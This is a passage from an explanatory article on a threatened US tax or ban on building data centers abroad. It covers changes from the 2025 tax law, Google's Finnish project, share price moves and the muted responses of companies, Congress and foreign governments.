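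The 2025 law also ended a tax advantage of foreign sites. Until the end of that year, a foreign subsidiary could earn profit equal to 10% of the value of its buildings and equipment without owing the American minimum tax on it, so a company could shelter more profit by owning more servers abroad. The law kept a lower tax rate, now about 14%, for certain profits that a company earns by serving foreign customers from the United States. If Google served some of its European AI customers from Ohio, it might pay about 14% on the profit instead of 21%.

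Google announced its Finnish project more than a year after Trump signed that law. This suggests that the electricity and the customers were worth more to Google than the tax advantages of building at home. A modest new tax would probably not change that.

The deductions have a clear benefit over a penalty because they make American data centers cheaper without making foreign ones more expensive, so companies can respond by building more in total. Neither the deductions nor a tax on data centers in Finland can supply a missing power line.

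### What followed the threat

As of early December 2026, the administration seems to have published no executive order, draft regulation or tax proposal to carry out the threat. No bill to impose the tax appears to have attracted press attention. The White House did not immediately answer Ehsan's request for comment. On 23 November, *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026) still described a ban as something Trump was looking to do.

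Investors may have been the first to react to the threat, though technology shares were falling generally that day and Ehsan says it is unclear how much Trump's remarks contributed. Digital Realty's shares fell 6.6% on the day of the threat and Equinix's fell 4.9%, while Amazon lost 4.1% and Alphabet and Microsoft a little under 3% each. It makes sense that Digital Realty and Equinix fell most, because they rent out data center space around the world.

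The companies have said little in public, and no large one seems to have announced that it would cancel or move a foreign project because of the threat. Amazon had said in October that it would invest €18 billion in Germany in 2027, partly in data centers, and Deutscher thought a significant tax might lead companies to revise such plans. The companies have reason to stay quiet, since one that objected could attract the attention Google had received, and one that canceled a project could lose customers over a tax that might never exist.

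According to Semblen, the South American news agency MercoPress expected opposition from the companies and Congress. So far, neither has had much to oppose. Technology and real estate lobbyists had spent the summer fighting possible costs on data centers at home, including chip tariffs and Wyden's tax. After the threat, the main action on data centers in Congress was the House's vote for the permitting bill, which contains no penalty for building abroad.

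Foreign governments do not seem to have formally protested or threatened to retaliate. China had threatened countermeasures that week, but over the chip rule. Other governments may reasonably be waiting for a written text.
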